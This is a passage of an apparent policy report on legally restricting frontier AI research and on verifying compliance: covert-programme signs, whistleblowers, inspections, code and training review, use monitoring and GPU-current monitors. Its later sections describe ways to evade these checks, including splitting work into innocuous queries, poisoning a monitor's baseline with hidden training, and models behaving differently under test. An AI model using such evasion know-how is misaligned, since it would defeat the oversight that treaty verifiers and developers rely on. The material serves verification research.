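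Mark and Scher see the Atomic Energy Act as a workable model for classifying AI research, but think Congress would have to pass a new law. They also expect courts to treat classification as a prior restraint, so the government would have to prove that a paper posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. This would be difficult for a training method, since someone would still need months and a lot of compute to produce anything dangerous with it. In the nuclear case, the scarcity of enriched uranium and plutonium also reinforced secrecy, because a design is useless without them.

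The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the US patent office forbid an inventor to disclose an invention if a defence agency considers disclosure a danger to national security, even when the inventor used no public money. Around 6,000 such orders have been in force in recent years. This power would do little to keep AI methods secret, because a researcher who posts a method online, or a company that keeps it as a trade secret, never applies for a patent.

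American policy on most other science has been the opposite of "born secret". In September 1985, after officials had complained that the Soviet Union was exploiting open American research, President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). It says that the results of federally funded fundamental research should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and that if security requires control, the agency should classify the work. Fundamental research means basic and applied work whose results scientists normally publish, not industrial development or proprietary research. Much AI research at universities meets this definition, but the unpublished methods of the leading companies do not. Statutes take precedence over the directive, so Congress could override it for AI.

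### Four measures, from grants to prison

European and international bodies generally test a limit on research in four steps. They ask whether it has a basis in law, whether it has a legitimate aim, whether a milder measure would work as well, and whether its benefits outweigh its burdens. American courts use other tests but ask similar questions. Saving lives is a legitimate aim everywhere, so most of the argument would be about the last two questions.

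A state that already capped training runs and controlled chips would have to show why those limits were not enough. Its best evidence would be that the compute needed for a given result keeps falling. If the historical trend continued, better methods would undermine the MIRI draft's training cap within about four years. If the slower estimates of algorithmic progress were right, a judge might ask why the research ban could not wait.

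**Ending public funding** needs only a budget decision in most countries, and no scientist has a right to a particular grant. But the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights presumes that a state may not remove programmes necessary for science without justification. The American government can choose what it pays for, but the law on using grants to influence universities is unsettled, and academics have won some cases over grants that the Trump administration cancelled. The measure's main weakness is that companies do most frontier research with private money, so a state that only cut grants would burden its universities and leave most of the danger in place. Ending funding could therefore fail a proportionality test that a stricter measure would pass, even though it is the mildest option.

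**Licensing large experiments** requires a statute, but it restricts the use of computers and leaves people free to discuss any idea. If the limit depends only on compute, American courts would probably ask whether the government has an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and whether the rule restricts more speech than it needs to. Mark and Scher think a system of approvals could survive in court. In a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required quick decisions, prompt review by a judge and a burden of proof on the censor. An AI licensing office would be wise to offer the same protections to applicants.

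A yearly limit of 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP would affect many university groups. A court might decide that registration was enough for them and that only larger projects should need a licence. A licence requirement based on a project's subject, such as new optimisers, would be harder to defend than one based on its size.

**Review before publication** is much more intrusive. The UN committee recognises a right, in principle, to publish research. The sentence "There shall be no censorship" appears in the paragraph of Germany's Basic Law on speech and the press, so a government might argue that it does not apply to science, but a scientific article is also a publication. In the United States, a compulsory review of private researchers' papers would have to meet the strict test for prior restraints, and blocking publication of the interpretability team's discovery almost certainly would not meet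 it. A narrower rule has a better chance. American courts enforce intelligence officers' promises to submit their writings for review, and a government could ask for similar promises from people who use its secret data or work in its laboratories.

**Criminal penalties for the research itself** need the strongest justification and the clearest wording. A computer scientist cannot tell in advance whether a project will "materially advance toward ASI", in the MIRI paper's wording, as readily as a German biologist can recognise a human embryo. The state would also have to show that fines and the loss of a licence would not deter people. It could probably show this for a company director who hid a data centre and ran a forbidden experiment, but its case would be much weaker against a mathematician who proved a theorem about optimisers with pencil and paper, because it would be punishing the thinking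 itself. Signing a treaty would not solve this problem in the United States, where treaties cannot override the Constitution.

So the second measure, with criminal penalties for people who deliberately evade it, is the most likely to survive in all these systems. Compulsory review of papers might be lawful in China and parts of Europe but probably not in the United States, which has several of the leading companies.

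### The NeurIPS dispute of March 2026

A court victory would not guarantee that researchers cooperate. In March 2026 NeurIPS, the leading conference on AI research, published a handbook that barred the conference from reviewing, editing or publishing work from organisations under American sanctions. The handbook linked to a database that included Huawei and Tencent, whose staff regularly present papers there.

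Chinese organisations reacted within days. According to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026), the handbook appeared on 23 March, and on 25 March the China Computer Federation told researchers not to submit papers or provide services to the conference. Nan Jiang, a professor at the University of Illinois, declined to review for the first time since 2020. Tang's *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (2026) reports that the China Association for Science and Technology accused the organisers of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges". *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics*, a Wired article republished by AI News, adds that the association stopped paying for travel to the conference and would no longer count its 2026 papers as achievements when awarding research money.

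The organisers backed down on 27 March. NeurIPS (2026) apologised and explained that, because of a misunderstanding with its lawyers, it had linked to a tool covering far more restrictions than it had to follow. The revised rule applies only to a narrower list, used mainly for terrorist and criminal groups. Even so, The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reported in April that some Chinese scientists had refused to help oversee the conference's reviews.

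The organisers had restricted far more than the law required, since American officials had confirmed in 2004 that ordinary peer review and copy-editing were legal. Universities and journals might be similarly overcautious about an AI research ban. However, the protest was mainly about one country's sanctions shutting out another's scientists. A treaty with the same limits for American and Chinese laboratories would remove that complaint, though perhaps not the resentment of people whose own projects had to stop. Government-affiliated bodies also led much of the protest, so it is an imperfect guide to what individual researchers think.

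### The case against forbidding research

*The Problems with Forbidding Science* (2009), by Gary Marchant and Lynda Pope, makes the best-known general argument against banning research. They think laws are too imprecise for fast-moving research, hard to enforce across borders and slow to change. They also argue that nobody can predict well what a ban will prevent, and that lawmakers may respond to improper influence. They prefer codes of conduct, voluntary standards and restrictions on publication.

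A treaty would meet part of this criticism. It could use a compute limit instead of a vague description, apply in many countries at once and let a technical body revise the details. But if officials can change the rules quickly, they can also misuse them more easily. A government could delay its critics' licences, favour a politically connected company or classify an embarrassing result. Kovács describes how academic freedom has declined in Hungary and Turkey, where governments have already used other powers against universities and scholars. Requiring written reasons, allowing appeals to independent judges and setting an expiry date would reduce the risk in countries whose courts can resist the government, but would help much less elsewhere.

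Voluntary codes avoid these dangers, but the 1981 encryption scheme shows that they can do little about someone who refuses. They are even less suited to companies that expect large profits from a discovery. If the publication limits that Marchant and Pope favour were compulsory, they would be harder to defend in an American court than requiring a licence for experiments.

Another objection is that a ban would prevent outsiders from checking what companies and governments tell them. In 1993 the American government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with a secret algorithm but keep a spare key for the police. A year later Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could defeat the police access because the chip relied on a 16-bit checksum, which a computer could forge after about 65,536 attempts on average. A secret review had not prevented this flaw. An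 AI agreement could preserve this kind of scrutiny by letting people test existing models and publish their findings, but independent researchers would still be unable to check claims about methods that only licensed laboratories could try.

Supporters of limits reply that restricting an experiment is different from restricting speech. Medical researchers need permission to test a drug on people, but they can publish any theory about it. Similarly, a licence requirement for large training runs would still let researchers describe new methods, argue about them and criticise the limits themselves. Rozenshtein quotes the legal scholar Orin Kerr's point that robbery is not a form of speech, even though robbing a bank would be the best way to teach someone how to do it.

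This reply is strong for a training run on thousands of chips and weaker for a small one. An AI researcher's experiment is often a short program, and the same file can explain an idea, test it and serve as a tool for others. A ban on running it would also prevent the researcher from getting results to publish. The reply does not work at all for the MIRI draft's rules on prohibited research, because they forbid publishing and teaching as well as experiments. For the draft to have a good chance in American courts, its drafters would have to drop the bans on publishing and teaching for private researchers and accept that untested ideas would keep circulating.

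## Recognising a national frontier research programme

A promise to stop research does little to reassure a rival that cannot tell whether the research has stopped. Courts and licensing offices can question people and seize records in their own country, but a foreign government has to rely mostly on what it can observe from outside, such as who travels, publishes, buys chips and pays for electricity. It is looking for a government-run or government-funded effort to find better methods of building the most capable AI. No treaty forbids such a programme today, so recent cases are not violations, but they show what ordinary activity looks like, which an analyst has to know before calling anything suspicious.

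### The papers that stopped appearing

In 1940 two Soviet physicists, Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak, discovered that uranium atoms occasionally split without any outside trigger. They published the finding in the American journal *Physical Review*. The next year Germany invaded, and Flyorov joined the air force. Early in 1942, while serving near Voronezh, he visited the university library to see whether anyone abroad had followed up on the discovery.

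In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had almost no papers on nuclear fission, and that the leading physicists in the field had stopped writing about it. Scientists had published about a hundred papers on fission in the year after its discovery, and Flyorov thought that such a busy field could not have run out of results in every laboratory at once. He concluded that the physicists were still working but keeping quiet, most likely because of a bomb. That April he wrote to Stalin to say so, and urged the Soviet Union to start its own work.

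Flyorov correctly inferred that the United States was pursuing a bomb before the Manhattan Project formally began in August 1942. American physicists had been withholding fission papers since 1940, at first by voluntary agreement, and by early 1942 their government was working on a bomb in earnest.

He could not tell from the missing papers where the work was happening, how far it had got or whether a bomb was possible. Moscow already had documents that Soviet spies had obtained from the British bomb project, though Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a deception. Historians disagree about how much the letter influenced the decision to restart Soviet uranium research that September. But it did provide separate evidence, since forged documents could not explain why papers had disappeared from American journals.

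### What silence means when companies keep secrets

Flyorov's reasoning depended on the habits of physicists, who in 1939 published almost everything they found, but the leading AI companies do not publish so freely. OpenAI left GPT-4's size, architecture, training data, training method and compute out of its 2023 technical report, citing competition as well as safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and requiring more approvals. Anthropic has said that it generally does not publish work that makes models more capable, because it does not want to speed up the field. Any of these companies could discover an important training method and keep it secret without any government involvement.

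The value of a sign depends on how much more often it appears when a secret programme exists than when none does:

odds after the sign = odds before it × P(sign if a programme exists) / P(sign if none exists)

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a secret programme exists, and a 90 per cent chance that such a programme would silence its researchers. In a field as open as physics was in 1939, the chance of the same silence without a programme might be 5 per cent. Silence is then 18 times as likely with a programme as without one, and observing it raises the probability of a programme from 10 to 67 per cent. For a company that usually keeps its methods to itself, the chance of silence without a programme might be 60 per cent. The ratio is then only 1.5, and the probability rises to just 14 per cent. These figures are invented, but the true ratio for a secretive company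 can't be much higher, because the company was already quiet.

Silence is still informative where researchers normally publish, as in universities and at most Chinese AI companies. Some Chinese companies are also unusually frank about their plans. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". If several such companies stopped discussing the subject within a few months of each other, that would be better evidence of a national programme than another year of silence from OpenAI.

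Even then, an analyst would have to rule out more ordinary explanations. A Chinese company that reached the frontier might start withholding its methods for the same commercial reasons as its American rivals. After the NeurIPS dispute of March 2026, a shortage of Chinese papers at that conference might reflect only a protest.

A halt in publication also takes time to detect. If a laboratory averages one relevant paper a month and the papers come out at random, the chance of three months in a row without a paper is e<sup>−3</sup>, or about 5 per cent. A single researcher who averages three papers a year has the same chance of publishing nothing for a whole year. Papers already under review when the work goes secret will keep coming out for some months, which lengthens the delay.

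### People, chips, buildings and money

**Travel limits** can appear before a programme has produced anything, and they show whom a government considers valuable. China is the clearest recent case. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* described requests that top researchers hand over their passports to their employers. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* reported in May 2026 that some people in advanced AI work needed official approval to go abroad. By late September the controls covered the spouses and children of some AI and chipmaking executives, even for short trips, according to a Bloomberg story that the Ukrainian site InternetUA relayed.

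The ordinary explanation is that Beijing fears losing people and technology to foreign companies. These fears grew after Meta bought the Chinese start-up Manus for $2 billion, a deal the government later ordered Meta to undo. Public rules that took effect on 15 September fit the same explanation. They allow exit bans on citizens who endanger "industrial or technological security", according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore said outsiders would learn how China applies the rules only once there were cases. A secret programme would probably need similar controls, so their existence is weak evidence of one. A sudden extension of the controls to an unexpected group, such as university mathematicians, would be stronger evidence.

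The movement of researchers into a country is just as ambiguous. *The returnees* (Liu, 2026) describes a growing number of AI researchers returning to China, but good jobs at companies such as DeepSeek could explain that.

**Government hiring** is also an early sign, since a programme needs staff before it has results. In December 2025 the American government announced a "Tech Force" of about 1,000 technologists, who would work on AI and other projects in federal agencies for two years. Its stated purpose was to modernise those agencies, and nothing in the announcement suggested frontier research. An analyst would learn more if a few dozen people with the skills a frontier programme needs, such as training large models and designing chips, all left their jobs for the same vaguely described employer.

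Secret budgets can show that a government has set aside money, sometimes a year or more before it spends it, but they seldom show what the money is for. The United States publishes only totals for its intelligence spending. It requested about $82 billion for its main national intelligence programme for 2026, up from about $73 billion for 2025. The increase could pay for a very large AI project, or for satellites, salaries and inflation.

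**Chip purchases and rentals** usually come months before the work they make possible. In July 2025 Bloomberg reviewed investment approvals, tenders and company filings and found plans for more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips at about three dozen data centres in western China. The documents did not show whether the builders had obtained the chips. That November the Wall Street Journal traced about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to a data centre in Jakarta, where a Shanghai company had arranged to use them. The arrangement appeared legal, and the company planned to work on finance and medicine. Both cases show that journalists can find large orders, but the orders only indicate how much computing capacity is planned, not what it will be used for.

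**Power and construction** are the easiest signs to see from outside. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a campaign group, used a thermal camera from the air and found 33 gas turbines giving off heat at xAI's data centre in Memphis, although xAI had applied for permits for only 15. A government with satellites could do at least as well. Large sites usually take a year or more to build, but xAI said it built the first stage of this one in 122 days, so other states may get little warning. Heat also looks the same whether the chips are testing new methods or answering customers' questions.

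**New state institutions** show that a government is bringing people, money and computers together. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) cites a congressional commission's public recommendation of a "Manhattan Project" for AI and discusses who should own and fund one. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which gives scientists AI tools, computing power and federal data through the Department of Energy. His order compared it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but its declared aim is faster progress in fields such as energy and materials. If such an institution later began recruiting people who train general-purpose models, that would be one sign that it was turning into a frontier AI programme. Extra security is not sufficient evidence. *America's Superintelligence Project* asserts that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every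 leading American laboratory, and anyone who believed that would tighten security whatever the laboratories were working on.

**A model that improves without a known cause** is usually the last sign to appear, because by then the research has succeeded. This sign would be most useful under an agreement that had stopped both larger training runs and research, since capabilities should then barely rise. Scher suggests that outsiders test models for unexplained gains, but treat a gain only as a reason to investigate further. Researchers cannot yet accurately predict a model's capabilities from what went into it, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Scher and colleagues point out that a new way of prompting can make an old model perform much better.

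A strong model may reveal little about its origin. In August 2026, Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Constantin (2026), in *A free AI model is winning over developers*, reported that it was free, could handle a million tokens at once and came from an unnamed provider that kept every prompt. Syzov (2026), in *Хто стоїть за новою ШІ «стелс-моделлю» Ox Alpha* ("Who is behind the new AI 'stealth model' Ox Alpha"), reported that many people first suspected Zhipu, then one technology site suggested an unreleased Microsoft model, and Reddit users argued confidently for both a Chinese and a non-Chinese origin. Euronews' *Ox Alpha* (2026) linked the release to growing fears that China would overtake the United States. Companies often test models anonymously before a launch, so the secrecy had an obvious commercial explanation. Anyone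 who treated Ox Alpha as evidence of China's progress was relying on a guess about who had made it.

### Why most alerts would be false

Watching people instead of institutions could mean watching thousands of them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They added up the contributors that six developers list for their models, from 168 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 to 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5, and got 2,708. They then raised the total to allow for companies such as Anthropic and xAI, which give too little detail to count. They also estimate that about 70,000 people, a wider group, attend the top AI conferences. Many attendees are students or work on subjects that no agreement would restrict, but a violator could come from among them.

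Suppose that 100 of the 70,000 are secretly doing prohibited research. An intelligence agency has a test, perhaps based on travel and publications, that flags half of the violators and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 50 violators and 699 of the other 69,900 people, so only about 7 per cent of the 749 alerts would be correct. As in the review of research projects, most alerts would be false because violators are rare.

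Now suppose the agency acts only when a second, equally accurate sign also flags the person. The result depends on whether the two signs are independent, meaning that a false alert from one does not make a false alert from the other more likely.

| Evidence required | Violators flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sign | 50 | 699 | 7% |
| Two independent signs | 25 | 7 | 78% |
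| Two signs that share an innocent cause | 25 | 350 | 7% |

If the two signs are independent, requiring both removes 99 per cent of the false alerts and half of the true ones. The agency misses 75 of the 100 violators, but it can take the remaining alerts seriously. In the last row, the second sign also appears in half of the innocent people whom the first one flagged, so requiring it removes true and false alerts at the same rate. The agency does more work, but an alert is no more likely to be true than before.

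Many of the signs of a secret AI programme share an innocent explanation. A government that regards AI as strategically important may restrict travel, discourage publication, pay for data centres and tighten security, even if companies are doing all the research for ordinary commercial reasons. An engineer at such a company could trigger three or four alerts at once. News reports can also share a source. The stories about Chinese travel limits in The Next Web and on InternetUA both rely on Bloomberg's unnamed sources, so together with Bloomberg's own report they are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. The published exit rules are separate evidence that the restrictions exist, but they don't add evidence about the reason for them.

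A better pair of signs would come from different kinds of evidence that are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. For example, if there is no programme, an unexplained purchase of chips and an employee's report are unlikely to coincide, unless the employee saw the chips arrive and drew the wrong conclusion.

Narrowing the group also reduces false alerts. If all 100 violators were among the 5,000 people at leading companies, the same single test would give 50 true alerts and 49 false ones. But a search limited to those companies would miss anyone working elsewhere.

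Lie detectors have the same problem. Scher lists them as a possible aid for officials interviewing researchers, although the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, doubted their reliability in 2003. Scher thinks even weak signals could prompt a closer look, which is reasonable if a failed test leads to more questions rather than punishment.

### Turning an alert into a finding

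An alert shows investigators where to look, but to accuse a state of breaking an agreement, they also need evidence of what the people, chips or money were for. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective way to find covert projects, and Article X of the MIRI draft gives both a formal role.

Under that article, the United States and China would each verify compliance separately, using their own intelligence services. Agencies could intercept communications, recruit sources and follow payments for chip rentals or salaries. They could also read scientific papers systematically, as the IAEA does in its nuclear inspections, to find people who break the rules openly. Article X also forbids states to interfere with each other's monitoring or to use "deliberate concealment measures" against it. Investigators could therefore also establish a violation by proving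 that a state had concealed a building, without first proving what went on inside.

Intelligence can be hard to use as public evidence because a government may refuse to reveal how it got the information. Scher and colleagues want the technical body to protect what it receives, and note that governments have given the IAEA satellite images and documents about Iran. Other members would still have to decide how much to trust evidence from one rival about another, and past intelligence failures over weapons programmes give them reason to be careful.

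Whistleblowers can explain the purpose of work that satellites can only photograph from above. The draft protects employees, contractors, officials and suppliers who report a violation in good faith, along with their families. Secrecy clauses in their contracts would be unenforceable against such reports, and states would have to offer them asylum. Retaliation would itself be a violation. By contrast, according to Scher and colleagues, nothing in the Non-Proliferation Treaty protects informants from government retaliation.

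The chance that someone reports depends heavily on how many people know. If each of n people has an independent chance q of reporting in a given year, the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>

If each member of a programme has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year (q), a programme of 200 people has an 87 per cent chance of producing a report within a year, and one of 10 people has a 10 per cent chance. Real programmes would probably be less likely to produce a report than the formula implies, because governments choose loyal staff and people who work together tend to share opinions. Scher and colleagues suggest paying informants to raise q. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher and colleagues acknowledge, though, that such payments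 between rival states may look like bribes for treason. Leaders could take the milder step of declaring publicly that secret frontier research is a serious offence even under orders, which would give nervous employees some protection if they reported it.

Whatever their motive, China's travel limits matter for whistleblowing because an offer of asylum is much less useful to a researcher whose employer holds their passport and whose spouse and children need permission to leave. If an agreement relied on whistleblowers, negotiators would have good reason to ask for limits on such controls.

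A state that suspects a particular site can first raise its concern with the other state, which has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. If the explanation is unconvincing, the accuser can ask the Executive Council to approve a challenge inspection, which takes place at short notice. The accused state must then grant access within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials may watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. Both states approve the members of the inspection team, and inspectors may report only what is relevant to the agreement.

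The weak point is that the Council must approve an inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled this procedure, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's council vote against it, and the accused state has no right to refuse. No state has ever asked for one, perhaps because accusing another government so openly can hurt the accuser. The MIRI draft needs a rule at least as strong, because its two most important members are also the two most likely to have something to inspect.

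The draft also allows no more than 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. If each of the 749 alerts in the earlier example pointed to a different site in the same country, inspectors would need more than 37 years to visit them all. So most of the sorting has to be done through interviews, records and requests for explanation before anyone asks for an inspection.

At the site, inspectors would look for records of ideas and experiments, which researchers usually keep because the work is hard to do without them. Scher proposes international search warrants for files and computers as well as buildings. An international judge accepted by the host country could approve them. A notebook, a code history and a witness who explains them would together be much stronger evidence than any pattern of travel or electricity use.

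### Research and large training runs leave different traces

Many of the visible signs are evidence of large computers rather than of a research programme. A company can train a large model using only published methods, and a small team can discover a new method without training anything large.

| Sign | Large training run | Research without one |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Thousands working together for weeks | Sometimes only a few, on short and varied jobs |
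| Power and buildings | Often a large, steady load at one site | Usually too little to stand out |
| People | A sizeable engineering team | Possibly one person |
| Publications | Little change if the methods are old | A gap, but only if the people used to publish |
| Result | A new model | Ideas, code and notes |

A training run could break the MIRI draft's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP without drawing much power. A thousand H100s could finish a run of that size in about a month, and they would draw only about 1.4 megawatts, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling and the rest of the server. The turbines at xAI's Memphis site could generate about 300 times as much. Satellites and power records are therefore useful for finding an attempt to match today's leading companies, but much less useful for finding a run just over the treaty's limit.

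Some research leaves almost no sign that outsiders could detect. Proving a theorem about optimisers needs no chips, and few are needed for experiments on very small models or for many attempts to get better answers from an open-weight model without retraining it. Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence service to notice a large effort with many researchers and chips, but acknowledge that a handful of people could explore a different approach to AI on commonly available hardware. Intelligence agencies might find such a group through a talkative colleague or a published result, but not reliably.

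The small groups matter less if inspectors can keep new methods off the chips they monitor, but inspectors cannot do this for chips they do not know exist. Scher therefore concludes that secret data centres are the hardest problem in verifying a research ban. A government with one could secretly test ideas, train models and run AI systems that do research.

A secret programme currently needs both experts and chips, so inspectors could notice it through either. Scher expects that chips alone will be enough once AI systems can do most of the research. Inspectors would then have to rely mainly on finding the chips.

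## Checking declared laboratories and researchers

When a state has declared a laboratory, inspectors know its address, staff and chips, and its owners have agreed to let them in. The inspectors must find any prohibited research among a much larger amount of permitted work on the same machines, without learning so much that the owners or their government would rather leave the agreement.

Scher's catalogue of 28 mechanisms is the most detailed list of ways to do this. Eight address covert projects, 12 address declared organisations that could easily do prohibited research, five address the use of declared chips, and three address the spread of capable models and methods. Scher lists the most promising mechanisms first in each group, but bases this ranking on an informal judgement of their benefits and drawbacks, not on tests. Scher describes the whole paper as early work.

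Article IX of the MIRI draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, would turn some of these ideas into law. Each state would need an agency that keeps in touch with researchers working close to the boundary, explains the rules to them and punishes violations. The Research Controls division would develop the international checks. The draft suggests interviewing researchers, tracking where people with relevant experience work, and placing American and Chinese auditors inside selected organisations.

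### Code, auditors and interviews

Five checks matter most at a declared laboratory.

| Check | What it examines | Who sees the contents | What a finding looks like | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated code review | Code, experiment logs and research documents | An AI system | A notice that a file contains a new training algorithm | Tools that search code for bugs and security holes |
| Resident auditors | Daily work, meetings and records | Auditors based at the laboratory | A project missing from the laboratory's declaration | Inspectors at American nuclear power plants |
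| Interviews | What researchers know of their own and colleagues' work | Interviewers, and perhaps an official from the researcher's own country | Accounts that conflict with each other or with the records | Interviews under the Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Training review | All the code for a training run | An AI system or inspectors | A method that is neither public nor approved | Loosely, the sharing of missile-test data under the START I treaty |
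| Use monitoring | Users' requests, models' answers and the tools models use | A classifier, then people for flagged cases | Requests that add up to a research project | Companies' own filters for dangerous requests |

**Automated code review** is first on Scher's list of checks for declared organisations. Many programmers already use AI systems to check their code for mistakes, so the basic tools exist. But an AI reviewer that can recognise a new training algorithm could probably also help invent one, so the agreement would have to control the reviewer as well. The reviewer could also miss code that the laboratory never showed it.

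A signed ledger would let inspectors confirm that nobody had rewritten the code a laboratory recorded in it. Whenever the laboratory saved new code, it would give inspectors a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Inspectors could later ask for the file and check that it still matched the hash. They would still need other evidence to find code that never entered the ledger.

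**Resident auditors** could notice such omissions because they see what people do all day. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. A nuclear inspector can compare a valve or a pressure reading with a written standard, while an AI auditor would often have to judge whether an idea is new. Few people can do that well, and many of them have worked for the companies they would be auditing.

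The closest example is the work behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and to private information about how the companies used and monitored AI. A METR employee also spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal monitoring. But the companies could redact private information, and they could withdraw without anyone announcing it. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with them affected which redactions it challenged. A treaty auditor would need a legal right to continue its inspection and report its findings even if the company objected.

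Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing*. At the lowest, auditors spend a few weeks on one system and largely believe what the company tells them. At the second, they spend months and check much more for themselves, but still assume nobody is deliberately deceiving them. The third level involves years of continuous access and should reveal most undisclosed large training runs. Only the fourth, "treaty-grade" level is meant to catch a well-resourced organisation that is trying to hide even small runs. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought this level was infeasible, but possible by late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

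They very roughly estimate that the two highest levels would cost several million dollars a year. That is trivial compared with what the leading companies spend on compute, so what is lacking is methods and trained people, not money. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that six American companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, so the number of auditors may soon grow. These auditors will check safety, though, and they can find a model safe without checking whether its developer used a new training method.

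**Interviews** need the least preparation. Under Article IX, American and Chinese officials would question people who have done restricted research or now work close to it. They could ask two colleagues separately what each did in a given week, then compare the answers with chip records. The researcher's home state could send an observer to prevent misconduct, but if that state had ordered a secret project, its observer would also discourage honest answers. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider interviews simple and well precedented, but are unsure how effective they would be, because the result depends on how well people lie.

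### When a secret discovery reaches a monitored machine

Suppose a small team working in secret finds a training method that needs a third of the usual compute. The team has only a few chips, so it wants to train a large model at a declared data centre. **Training review** would require it to submit all the code for the run. Reviewers would compare each part with methods that are already public or approved, and the new method would stand out regardless of where it was developed. Inspectors would therefore have a chance to stop the team from putting the discovery to use, even though they had missed the research.

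Scher considers this check especially valuable. It should also remain workable as methods improve. Koopmanschap and Barten argue in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that inspectors can still control known facilities even if a dangerous model comes to need far fewer chips, because they monitor each chip individually and can cut the power as a last resort. Finding hidden chips, by contrast, gets harder as the number needed falls. Their argument covers technical feasibility but not legal or political obstacles.

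The main weakness is that a team with its own secret data centre may not need a declared one. The low training cap in the MIRI draft makes this worse. A thousand H100s could reach the cap in a month, while Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites reliably detect sites only when they have about 10,000. With the new method, the hidden site could produce a model that would previously have taken 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and the declared sites, though larger, could not legally do bigger training runs. Training review is therefore strongest when hidden sites are very small, or when the legal cap is well above the amount of training they can do.

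Even a team with a secret data centre would want more chips to run its finished model for millions of customers, or as thousands of research agents. Scher's catalogue includes a rule that declared chips may run only approved models, which would keep the team from using those chips. But this rule comes last among the checks on chip use. It would require proof of which model a chip is running, and the nearest precedent, software meant to stop people from copying films and music, has a poor record.

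Training review could also miss discoveries that leave the code unchanged. A team that found a better way to choose training texts could select them elsewhere, then submit an ordinary training program with an unusually good set of texts. Researchers have proposed ways to prove which data went into a model, but Scher thinks these need more work before inspectors can use them. Even then, inspectors would have to work out why the texts were better.

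START I, the 1991 American-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, gives some reason to think that rivals might accept a check this intrusive. Each side gave the other nearly all the data that its missiles transmitted during test flights, along with any equipment and instructions needed to read them. Rivals have thus handed over technical records of their most important weapons when they wanted the same in return. But training code would reveal more than flight data did, because a rival could learn from it how to build the model.

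### Monitoring what models are asked to do

A company that only runs existing models can still contribute to prohibited research if its customers or staff use those models to do it. **Use monitoring** would apply classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to every request and answer. AI companies already run such filters to catch people seeking help with biological weapons. Scher expects that extending the filters to AI research would be fairly easy, but that proving to a foreign inspector that they cover all requests and answers would be very hard.

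Users can also disguise their work by splitting a project into a hundred ordinary programming questions or describing a training method as a statistics problem. A stricter filter would catch more of this, but it would also flag more innocent users. If a service handled 100 million conversations a day and its filter wrongly flagged one in 10,000, human reviewers would receive 10,000 innocent conversations daily.

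In November 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that existing models were not obviously capable enough for their use in research to matter much. Models have since designed and run research projects with little help, so an agreement signed now would need to monitor model use from the start. The methods for doing so aren't ready. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 ways to monitor, verify or control how people use AI models. Fifteen rely on components already in commercial use, but Ansari rates none as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself.

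### Checking without seeing the contents

Several projects from 2025 and 2026 try to let inspectors check a machine's work without reading its contents. The simplest measures electric current. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current while the chip answered requests or was idle. A program learned these patterns, without any recordings of AI training, and raised an alarm when the current deviated from them.

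Kimpson then hid short bursts of training among ordinary requests. The monitor detected all 188 bursts, typically three seconds after training began, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. This is impressive for a device that has no access to the data. But the test used a small model on a single chip, and nobody adjusted the hidden training to evade this monitor. If 10,000 chips each produced false alarms at the same rate, inspectors would get more than 1,100 an hour. They would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for many chips departing from the pattern at the same time.

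The laboratory could also undermine the initial recording by secretly training a model while inspectors make the recording on its chips. In Kimpson's experiment, adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm level made the monitor miss one kind of hidden training completely. The monitor still detected openly run training, so an inspector who tested it that way would have thought it was working.

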